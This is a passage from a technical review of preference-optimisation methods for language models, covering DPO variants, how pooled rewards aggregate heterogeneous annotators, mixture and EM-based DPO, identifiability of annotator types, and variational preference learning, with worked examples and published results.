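so βθ = −0.5 and a = 2.5, with δ = 1 for response 3. Every pair now fits exactly and the counts no longer matter. At β = 1 this gives θ = −0.5 and an average reward of 2.20. That is better than DPO with any of the counts in the table, but below the two-stage result because β = 1 is too small for the approximation to be accurate. As β grows, the two solutions converge.

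On a real dataset, AuxDPO gives each response its own δ and penalizes violations of the restriction, which requires the sum of the responses' gradient vectors, weighted by their δs, to be zero. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so these vectors can easily be linearly independent, in which case every δ must be zero. Enforcing the restriction exactly on the dataset would then reduce AuxDPO to DPO. Any benefit in this case comes from using a soft penalty, which the theory does not cover.

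The benefit in the experiments was substantial. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested whether they ranked the better response higher on two benchmarks. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B generated answers to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
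|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The comparison includes no two-stage model, so it does not show whether AuxDPO moved the policy towards the two-stage solution or helped in some other way, for example by letting the δs absorb noisy labels.

### When no reward fits the preferences

A larger policy class removes the misfit that Gopalan and colleagues study, but not the one that Wills, Li and colleagues study in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Because odds multiply along a chain under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that DPO predicts around any triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to zero. Wills and colleagues square the sum of the true log-odds around each of many random triangles and call the average the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when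 the preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time but A and C are even, the log-odds add up to 0.85 + 0.85 + 0 = 1.69. If the three corners of a triangle are independent random draws from these responses, all three differ in 2/9 of cases, and the sum is zero in the rest. The triangle-curl is therefore 2/9 × 1.69² ≈ 0.64. For a model that can express any score, the unavoidable extra loss is at most 1/24 of this, or 0.027. The best Bradley–Terry fit has an extra loss of 0.025 (the earlier 0.037 times the 2/3 of random pairs that contain two different responses), so the bound is close here. Under further conditions, the extra loss also has a lower bound, about 0.01 in this case, which holds however large the network is.

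Preferences with a consistent order can also cause this problem. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.41 rather than zero.

Wills and colleagues also derive a bound for finite datasets with separate terms for network size, triangle-curl and sampling error. A larger network reduces the network-size term but can increase the sampling-error term. They then convert the loss into an accuracy that measures how often the policy, compared with the reference, raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. They caution that high accuracy doesn't guarantee better text, since both responses may lose probability. A reward model that gives each response a single score has the same problem with triangle-curl, so this is no reason to prefer two-stage training.

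### Other losses with the same optimum

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, generalise DPO without changing the policy it aims for. Let R = exp(−margin), which is the policy's implied odds that an annotator would prefer the rejected response. Training should bring R to the true odds. For any strictly convex function h, the Bregman divergence measures the distance between them as

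h(true odds) − h(R) − h′(R)(true odds − R)

which is the height of h above its tangent line at R. Nobody knows the true odds, but they can be removed from the formula. Multiplying by them turns an average over recorded choices into one over the reversed choices, for which R becomes 1/R. This leaves a loss that the policy and reference can supply:

average of h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

One choice of h gives log(1 + R), the DPO loss. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, every h leads to the same optimum, but in practice the choice matters because it changes each pair's weight. DPO's weight on the margin is proportional to R/(1 + R), while the variant that Kim and colleagues recommend uses (R^(k+1) + R^(−k))/4, with adjustable k. Both weights are 0.5 at a margin of 0. At a margin of 2, DPO's weight falls to 0.12, while the variant's rises to 0.69 for k = 0.5.

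The variant thus keeps increasing the margin on pairs that the policy already orders correctly. If k is zero or more and a pair has only one recorded choice, its loss can keep falling indefinitely, so the margin stays finite only if training is limited. These losses all depend on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so they permit displacement, as DPO does.

On a dialogue task with Pythia-2.8B, the variant won 57.0% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, against 48.5% for DPO, and its output was more diverse (entropy 3.01 against 2.80). Other generalisations of DPO mostly improved one measure and worsened the other. Applying the variant to SimPO, which has no reference policy, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 53.7% to 55.9%.

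### A marginal likelihood that reduces to imitation

Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, treat the response as a hidden variable. Their method, MMPO, starts from the log-likelihood of a desired output with the response summed out:

log Σ_y π(y | x) exp(r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x))

The sum over all responses is intractable, so they keep only the two in the preference pair. Writing s for log π + r + β log π_ref, this leaves log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)). Its gradient raises the log-probability of both responses, with weight σ(s_w − s_l) on the chosen one and σ(s_l − s_w) on the rejected one. It therefore favours the chosen response only if s_w is already the larger. To encourage this, MMPO adds a DPO-style term, log σ(s_w − s_l), which equals s_w − log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)). The complete objective is

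log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) + log σ(s_w − s_l) = s_w

The published code adds the two terms with equal weight, so they cancel in this way. The code also replaces the unknown rewards with constants, so log π(y_w | x) is the only part of s_w that changes with the policy. MMPO is therefore supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and neither β nor the rejected response affects its gradient. This explains one of Najafi and Fyshe's main findings, that MMPO's results hardly change with β.

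Their experiments are still useful for comparing imitation with DPO. The table gives each method's best length-adjusted win rate against the model before preference training.

| Model size | MMPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1% | 16.3% |
| 360 million | 67.5% | 71.8% |
| 1 billion | 67.3% | 51.5% |
| 8 billion | 63.4% | 64.5% |

At 8 billion parameters, DPO also scored higher on general benchmarks (57.4% against 54.8%). In an ablation with the 360-million-parameter model, Najafi and Fyshe removed the DPO-style term, leaving the two-response marginal likelihood. Win rates rose slightly, but the best benchmark accuracy fell.

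### Whether a separate reward model is worth its cost

Two-stage training requires an extra model and repeated sampling from the policy, but Swamy and colleagues found a clear gain from it in a controlled experiment on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models. Information theory would lead us to expect no gain, because neither a reward model trained on the same comparisons nor the policy's own samples contain new information about people's preferences.

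One experiment compared offline and online training, using the DPO loss in both arms. The offline arm trained on the human comparisons. The online arm fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Judged by GPT-4o, the online arm's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across dataset sizes. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO.

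Several explanations for the gain from online training fit the evidence poorly. Both arms used the same optimiser, regulariser and hyperparameters. Nearly tripling the online dataset by adding prompts barely helped, which counts against the explanation that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from one model, so the gain did not depend on a reward model's ability to learn from more varied data.

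Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, which requires considering every possible continuation. Fitting the reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. As evidence, ordinary reward models predicted held-out choices better than implicit rewards did, and reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries.

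The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should vanish where judging is as hard as writing. Online training added about one point for two-word summaries, and nothing when the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Both results fit the prediction but could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that cannot predict the hidden reference will supply poor labels.

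Gopalan and colleagues explain the gap differently. If the policy class cannot express the true reward, DPO's solution depends on which pairs annotators happened to compare, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. Under Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, the gap should disappear with unlimited data. The gap stayed roughly constant in their experiment, but they believe the dataset was far too small to reach that limit, so the result does not settle which explanation is right. Money is better spent on more comparisons if the policy is merely hard to learn, and on a separate reward model or a larger policy if it cannot express the reward.

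## Modelling annotators of several unobserved types

DPO and two-stage training both fit one reward function to everyone's choices. When annotators want different things, the fitted function may not match any annotator's reward, or even the average of their rewards. One alternative is to treat each annotator's type as a hidden variable and learn a separate policy for each type.

### What a pooled reward learns

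Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A by 1, the other 30% prefer B by 5, and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model. A random annotator then chooses A with probability

0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−5) = 0.512 + 0.002 = 0.514

so a pooled fit puts A's reward 0.06 above B's. But the average reward is higher for B, by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that such reversals can be arbitrarily costly. Here the majority's term alone exceeds 1/2, so A would still win if the minority preferred B by 500.

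The reversal happens because the logistic function flattens out. A preference of 1 moves a person's choice probability 0.23 away from 1/2, and a preference of 5 moves it 0.49 away, so a preference five times as strong has only about twice the effect. Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are linear in features of the text and the feature differences are Gaussian, the pooled reward is proportional to a weighted average of individual rewards. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who choose almost at random get the most weight. The formula implies that a person's contribution levels off as their preferences become stronger, although Aouad and colleagues say it shrinks to zero. For strong preferences, the weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength, so the product of the two stays about constant.

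Whether average reward is the right goal is a separate question. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under weak conditions, the choices determine a combined ranking only if the rule for combining the types' rewards is a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes maximising the lowest reward among the types, because a different constant can be added to each type's reward without changing the choices. They favour weighting every person equally but describe the choice of weights as a social question. Because choice noise sets the unit of reward, someone who answers consistently counts as caring more than someone with the same concerns who answers carelessly.

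### Borda count

With many responses, the pooled reward follows a known voting rule. Suppose the two responses in each pair are independent draws from a distribution D. Setting the derivative of the pooled loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives the same matching of wins as before:

Σ_y′ D(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ_y′ D(y′) P(y beats y′)

The right-hand side is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a random draw from D. This is y's normalised Borda count, named after the voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the rewards and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. Shirali and colleagues state the result for DPO, whose implicit rewards follow this order given unlimited data and a flexible enough policy.

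Borda count can favour a response that few people care about. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally common types judge summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, so DPO ranks it first. Its fitted lead is only 0.013, so training barely changes the policy. At β = 0.1, the target for the average reward would multiply the odds of the short summary over the medium one by 28, whereas DPO multiplies them by 0.88.

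DPO's ranking also depends on which responses the developers sample. Suppose one type of annotator gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. If the first two responses are sampled equally often, DPO prefers the second only if the third makes up less than 3.7% of the samples, and otherwise prefers the first. Sampling all three equally often therefore puts the first above the second, but doubling everyone's choice noise corrects their order. More noise helps because it keeps choice probabilities on the steeper part of the logistic curve, where they better reflect the strength of a preference.

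To see how common this sensitivity is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, some change in how often each option appears would change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the winner. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability away from uniform was enough to change the ranking.

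### What anonymous comparisons cannot determine

No other loss function can fully solve the problem with the same data. Consider a second population in which everyone's reward for A is 0.055 higher than for B. Its members also choose A 51.4% of the time, so even unlimited anonymous comparisons of A and B can't distinguish it from the 70/30 population. Yet A has the higher average reward in the second population, while B has the higher average in the first. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of choice, no method can guarantee the correct ranking by average reward without information about the annotators.

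Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses one response over another with probability σ(κ × utility difference), where κ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, between the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach and the average utility of the policy the method produces.

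The 70/30 example fits this setting with κ = 5. The majority values A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, so always giving A yields 2.1 times less value than always giving B.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least κ/2 | at least κ/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | κ/2 | κ/2 |
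| RLHF and DPO | at least κ, at most of order κ² | at least exponential in κ |

The entries are approximations for large κ. The exact lower bound on distortion for any method is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.53 at κ = 5, so with sharp choices even the best method can lose more than half of the achievable utility. Under a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is unbounded if developers do not sample the two responses in a pair independently.

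Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies and returns one that annotators prefer to any other permitted policy at least half the time. In the 70/30 example it also chooses A, which wins 51% of the time. It does better in the worst case, but the bounds do not predict the loss in a typical population. Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses.

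### Recovering the average reward with extra assumptions or data

Aouad and colleagues keep the anonymous data and assume that people's reward differences are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average reward. If the two averages are equal, symmetry means that each response is chosen half the time, and raising one response's average raises the chance that people choose it. The 70/30 population violates the assumption because its types deviate from the average difference by 1.8 and −4.2.

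Even with symmetry, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit can go wrong when it has to fit several kinds of pair at once. Suppose that clarity is worth 1 per unit to everyone, while detail is worth 6 per unit to half the annotators and −4 to the rest, an average of 1. Annotators compare three kinds of pair equally often:

| First response, relative to the second | Average reward difference | First response wins | Pooled fit predicts |
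|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit more detailed | 1 | 50.8% | 58% |
| 1 unit clearer | 1 | 73.1% | 68% |
| 1 unit more detailed, 0.8 units less clear | 0.2 | 50.1% | 43% |

For all three kinds of pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward, but the pooled fit orders the third kind wrongly. No single reward function reproduces all three rates, and because annotators disagree about detail, the pooled fit gives it too little weight. The sign estimator chooses the reward function that agrees with the most recorded choices, regardless of the size of the reward differences. With unlimited data, it orders all three kinds of pair correctly.

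Ignoring the size of the differences means the method needs more data. In the third row, the standard error of the observed rate is at least as large as the majority's margin until annotators have made about 140,000 judgements. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the angle between the estimated and true average taste vectors shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The loss also has no useful gradient, so they replace the sign with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. The estimator recovers the direction of the average reward but not its size, so a value of β that worked for an ordinary reward model may not work here.

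*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 simulated people. For each one, the paper gives GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and asks how likely that person is to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. It then fits a linear reward to each simulated person and treats the average reward as correct. With 200,000 training choices, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated reward and this average from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 12% to 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. However, a language model's imitation of survey respondents may understate how much real people differ. The ICML 2026 version of the paper also reports that the estimator predicts more accurately than the standard method on real human-feedback datasets.

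Shirali and colleagues collect more information instead. If one annotator of every type judges each pair, the odds of a unanimous verdict for y over y′ are the product of the individual odds:

∏_u exp(Δ_u) = exp(U × average Δ)

where u runs over the U types and Δ_u is type u's reward difference. Unanimous pairs therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model of the average reward, multiplied by U. Training DPO on these pairs alone, with the margin multiplied by U, recovers the right policy.

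The disadvantage is that it discards a lot of data. A panel of seven people from the majority and three from the minority would agree on whether A or B is better in about one trial in 10,000, and would almost always choose B when they did. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this direct kind that reaches the right policy must discard all pairs on which annotators disagree. Learning a reward for each type and averaging the rewards avoids discarding these pairs, but requires more models.

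They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on dialogue data relabelled by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Using unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To get a label for every pair, they redrew the three simulated choices until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

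A cheaper correction needs only two choices from each person. These allow an estimate of how much reward differences vary between people, which enters the predicted choice probability as

σ(average Δ) + ½ σ″(average Δ) × variance of Δ

In the 70/30 example, the average alone predicts that A wins 31% of the time. Adding the variance term raises the prediction to 62%, but the true rate is 51%. The correction overshoots because the approximation is poor when tastes differ this much.

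### The mixture likelihood and its EM algorithm

A mixture model keeps the types separate. Let s_k be the share of annotators of type k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that someone of type k would make annotator i's j-th recorded choice. With the type summed out, the log-likelihood is

Σ_i log Σ_k s_k ∏_j P_k(i, j)

Chidambaram and colleagues give each type its own policy π_k and set P_k to the DPO choice probability, σ(margin) with π_k in the margin. They call the method EM-DPO. The sum inside the logarithm ties all the policies together, so they maximise the evidence lower bound instead. Writing γ_ik for the approximate posterior probability that annotator i has type k, the bound is

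Σ_i Σ_k γ_ik [log s_k + Σ_j log P_k(i, j) − log γ_ik]

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates two steps:

1. **E-step.** Hold the shares and policies fixed and set γ_ik to the exact posterior, which is s_k ∏_j P_k(i, j) divided by the sum of the same expression over all types.
2. **M-step.** Hold γ fixed and maximise over the shares and policies. The shares appear only in Σ_k (Σ_i γ_ik) log s_k. Since they must add to one, the best s_k is the average of γ_ik over annotators. Each policy appears only in its own term, which is the ordinary DPO objective with every pair from annotator i weighted by γ_ik.

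Exact EM steps never lower the log-likelihood, but they can stop at a poor solution. If all the policies start as identical copies with equal shares, the E-step gives every annotator the same probability for each type, the M-step changes every policy in the same way, and the policies never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a clustering of the annotators. Their derivation includes β in the choice probabilities, but the published summary of the algorithm omits it. At β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, an implementation that follows the summary multiplies every margin by ten, which pushes the E-step's type probabilities much too close to 0 or 1.

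### One type per annotator or one per comparison

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, also fit a mixture of policies, which they call experts, but draw a new type for every comparison. In terms of plates, z moves inside the comparison plate. The log-likelihood becomes

Σ_i Σ_j log Σ_k w_k(x) P_k(i, j)

In Mix-DPO, the weights w_k are the same for every prompt. In MoE-DPO ("mixture of experts"), a small gating network computes them from the prompt and, optionally, information about the user.

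Suppose an annotator makes three choices, and the two types are equally common. Under type 1 the choices have probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and under type 2 they have probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. If the annotator has the same type for all three choices, the products of these probabilities are 0.504 and 0.060, so the posterior probability of type 1 is 0.504/0.564 = 0.89. If every comparison has its own type, the E-step computes a separate posterior for each choice.

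| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under type 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability under type 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Posterior of type 1, one type per annotator | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Posterior of type 1, one type per comparison | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

These posteriors are the training weights in the next M-step. The second policy trains on these choices with weight 0.11 when each annotator has one type, and with weights between 0.25 and 0.42 when each comparison has its own type. With one type per comparison, the two policies therefore share more of their training data and differ less. This model suits data in which each label follows one of several criteria and the dataset does not record which.

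Bohne and colleagues' published loss contains only the expected log-probability of the choices. They argue that the KL term disappears when q is the exact posterior. The KL from q to the true posterior is then zero, but the bound contains the KL from q to the mixture weights, which is 0.057 for the first choice in the table. Omitting this term does no harm in an M-step that holds q fixed and updates only the policies. If gradients also pass through q, the loss no longer matches the likelihood.

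### Results of the mixture methods

Chidambaram and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on simulated choices based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The 1,500 training users answered 32 questions each, and the algorithm had no access to their countries. For each country, the evaluation used the policy in the mixture with the largest average margin on that country's test data.

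| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate DPO policies, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than a single policy for two countries and less accurate for the other two. Its margins were larger than the single policy's for all four, and also larger than those of policies trained with the countries known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the algorithm found structure within countries, but larger margins without better accuracy can also mean overconfidence.

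A developer who does not know a new user's type needs one policy for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues train one to minimise the largest regret of any type, where regret is the reward a type loses compared with its own best policy. The arbitrary constant in each type's reward cancels in this difference, whereas it would affect the result of maximising the lowest reward. The largest regret was 1.73 on the opinion data, against 3.18 for one DPO policy and 3.54 for picking a policy from the mixture at random. The calculation uses rewards from the learned policies, so it depends on EM having found the right types.

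Bohne and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from preference pairs labelled for sentiment, informativeness or grammar. They compared one DPO model with mixtures of three experts. The experts either shared all but the final layer or were separate models.

| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, shared | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
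| Mix-DPO, separate | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

Both mixtures improved on two of the three measures, but the shared experts probably did not specialise much. Their average posterior weights started at 0.33 and moved only to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The separate experts had three times as many parameters as the DPO model, which could account for part of their gain.

The gating network had a clearer task in a second experiment, on film and book reviews. Bohne and colleagues first trained it to distinguish film prompts from book prompts, with about 65% accuracy. MoE-DPO then raised the sentiment score from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. The book score was 0.709 when they froze the gate during preference training, so training it jointly with the policies helped on books. But DPO had no comparable training on labelled prompts.

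### Which data identify the types

An EM algorithm always returns a set of types, even if the data cannot determine them. If two equally common types of user have opposite tastes, one binary choice per user cannot reveal this, but one choice among three responses can. Suppose half the users give three responses rewards of t, 0 and −t, and the other half give them −t, 0 and t. Users split evenly on every pair, whatever the value of t. But when choosing among all three, 33% choose the second response if t = 0, 24% if t = 1 and 12% if t = 2.

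Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics. It applies to rewards that are linear in known features, and shows that choices among at least three responses identify the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited users with one choice each. It needs three further conditions:

- Very strong tastes are rare enough that the distribution's moments determine it.
- The features vary freely over a region around zero.
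- Tastes are independent of the prompts and responses that users see.

The last condition fails when people write their own prompts. Many different binary choices by the same user can also identify that user's tastes, but the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, and a language model has many features.

A simulation tested the theorem with three personalities that judge descriptive phrases. The first two had exactly opposite tastes and were equally common, and each user made one choice. The table gives the accuracy of predicting each personality's choices.

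| Training | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helped with the two opposite personalities, but accuracy stayed far below what was possible when the types were known. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, so identifiability may not explain the whole gain.

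Older research seems to contradict the negative result for pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that anonymous pairwise choices identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models for almost all parameter values if there are at least five items. Four items are too few because they give only 6 choice probabilities for 7 unknowns (three reward differences for each type and one share). Five items give 10 probabilities for 9 unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and computer algebra to prove uniqueness.

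The two results are compatible because "almost all" allows exceptions, and opposite tastes in equal shares are one of them. Zhang and colleagues describe two populations in which users split evenly on every pair of items. In the first, half the users like items 1 and 2 equally and the other half dislike both. In the second, half like item 1 and dislike item 2, and the other half have the reverse tastes. The difference matters to a developer because the two items appeal to the same people only in the first population. Populations close to such an exception are identifiable in principle, but identifying them may require enormous datasets. The theorem also covers only two types and a fixed list of items that people compare in every combination, whereas new responses keep appearing in language data.

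Asking the same person the same question twice gives different information. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) distinguish three causes of an even split: everyone may be choosing at random, people may have stable opposite preferences, or they may have no preference and pick a response only because the form requires one. Anonymous forced choices identify only the average direction of preference. Repeated questions identify stable disagreement through a simple relation:

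disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2

where τ is the variance between people in their average answer, with the two possible answers coded as 1 and −1. In the 70/30 population, two random people disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice disagrees with themselves only 28% of the time. In the population where everyone prefers A by 0.055, both figures are 50%. Repeats therefore distinguish two populations that anonymous choices could not. They do not yet give the average reward, because two measured quantities cannot determine one share and two reward differences. A third repeat would be enough for two types. All this assumes that people answer afresh each time, and anyone who remembers their earlier answer will look more consistent than they are.

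Letting people abstain identifies the share who have no preference, but separating all three causes requires both abstentions and repeated answers. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions for which a developer should average out noise, personalise the model or ask for more information, and only the combined data reliably led to the right decision. For the thresholds in that simulation, their guarantee requires about 9,000 people to answer a single question twice for 95% confidence. The simulation itself used at most 64 repeats per question, but most preference pairs receive only one judgement, so a developer would have to pool repeats across similar questions.

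## Inferring continuous hidden variables with an encoder

A mixture model needs a fixed number of types, and each extra type adds another policy to train. Tastes can also differ by degree along many dimensions, such as length, tone and caution. A vector z of real numbers, passed to a single reward network, can represent these differences. The posterior over z usually has no closed form, which rules out an exact E-step.

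### Amortised inference

Variational inference can fit a separate Gaussian q(z) to each annotator by adjusting its mean and variance until the ELBO stops rising, but this requires a new optimisation for every person, including users who arrive after training. Amortised inference instead trains one network, the encoder, to map a person's past choices to the mean and variance of q. Training the encoder takes a lot of compute, but inferring q for a new user then takes only one pass through it.

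Suppose z is a user's taste for detail, with a standard Gaussian prior, and each of the user's n reports equals z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has mean n/(n + 1) times the average report and variance 1/(n + 1). An encoder trained only on users with eight reports could learn to multiply the average by 8/9 and always output a variance of 1/9, which is exact for those users. For a new user with two reports that average 1.5, it gives a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.11, while the exact values are 1 and 0.33. Amortisation therefore adds a source of error, because the encoder may not output the right distribution even if the variational family contains it.

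### The objective of Variational Preference Learning

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) trains the encoder and the reward network together. For language models, Poddar and colleagues use these steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, called an embedding.
2. The encoder processes the pairs that a user has judged, combines them with an attention layer, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of z.
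3. The program draws z = μ + sε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Gradients can then pass through the random draw to μ and s.
4. The reward network scores two responses from another comparison by the same user, with z as an extra input.

The objective is the average log-probability of the user's choices minus a weighted KL term. As shown earlier, it matches the exact bound only if the weight is one divided by the user's number of comparisons, or 0.125 for eight comparisons. Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001 on a toy language dataset and 0 on their main one. At a weight of 0, the objective does not penalize a narrow q. Random variation in z usually makes predictions worse, so the best q puts all its probability on a single value. The main language results therefore support conditioning rewards on past choices, but they are not evidence for the variational part of the method. In the robot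 experiments, the weight moved repeatedly between 0 and 1 during training.

### Rewards on different scales

Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, and both this constant and the size of the reward differences can vary with z. If simulated users always choose the better option, the likelihood doesn't limit how large the rewards grow, so their scale can differ greatly between users. Poddar and colleagues found that this made it harder to train one policy for all users.

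Their solution replaces the reward of a state s with its average chance of beating other states s′ from the dataset:

average over s′ of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z))

Suppose one user's rewards for three states are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 0, 10 and 20. Averaging over the same three states gives new rewards of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 for the first user and 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for the second. The second user's range falls from 10 times the first's to 1.6 times. The new reward is the user's normalised Borda count, so it preserves each user's ranking but depends on the comparison states and compresses strong preferences.

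In a maze task, this rescaling gave a higher success rate than unscaled rewards or rewards divided by their maximum. Dividing by the average reward failed badly. In a robot arm task, dividing by the maximum worked about as well as this rescaling.

### Results in 2024

Poddar and colleagues simulated all their users because they found no large, realistic dataset of people with divergent preferences. In the Pets dataset, two types of user agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about dogs and cats. In the second dataset, based on UltraFeedback, each type of user prefers the response that GPT-4 scored higher on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on GPT-2.

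| Data | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

In the two-type UltraFeedback test, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the types agreed, so one past choice was enough to identify a user's type, and a single reward model could not beat guessing. The encoder's task was also easier because the past choices came from a small fixed set of questions. VPL still beat the single reward model when a quarter of these choices were flipped, which is plausible because a majority vote over eight of them would identify the right type 93% of the time. When half were flipped, the choices contained no information about the user's type, and the two models did equally well.

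In the robot experiments, users differed in where they wanted a simulated robot to go or put things. When the maze had two possible goals, the single reward model averaged them and its policy went to the wrong place. VPL's policy succeeded almost as often as one trained with the true goals. VPL also beat the other methods when the maze had ten goals, and when 100 users ranked five places to put a bowl.

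For a kitchen-tidying robot, accuracy rose with the number of questions, because some questions were about objects that all users would put in the same place. Poddar and colleagues therefore used the encoder's uncertainty to choose questions that should reveal the most about z, and the policy then performed as well with half as many questions.

### Posterior collapse

The failure Kim and Kim found in VPL is called posterior collapse. The encoder outputs the prior whatever choices it is given, and the reward network gives the same rewards for every z. The KL term is then zero, and the model is an ordinary reward model shared by all users. A q can also be wide because the user has made few informative choices, but in a collapsed model even many informative choices leave q unchanged.

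Kim and Kim compared VPL with their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), on data with two or four types. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs. "Active" is the percentage of the 1,024 coordinates of z whose mean varies noticeably between users.

| Types | KL weight | VPL accuracy | VPL active | SPL accuracy | SPL active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.5% | 0% | 63.6% | 92% |
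| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.5% | 91% | 63.4% | 90% |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 57.3% | 0% | 61.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |
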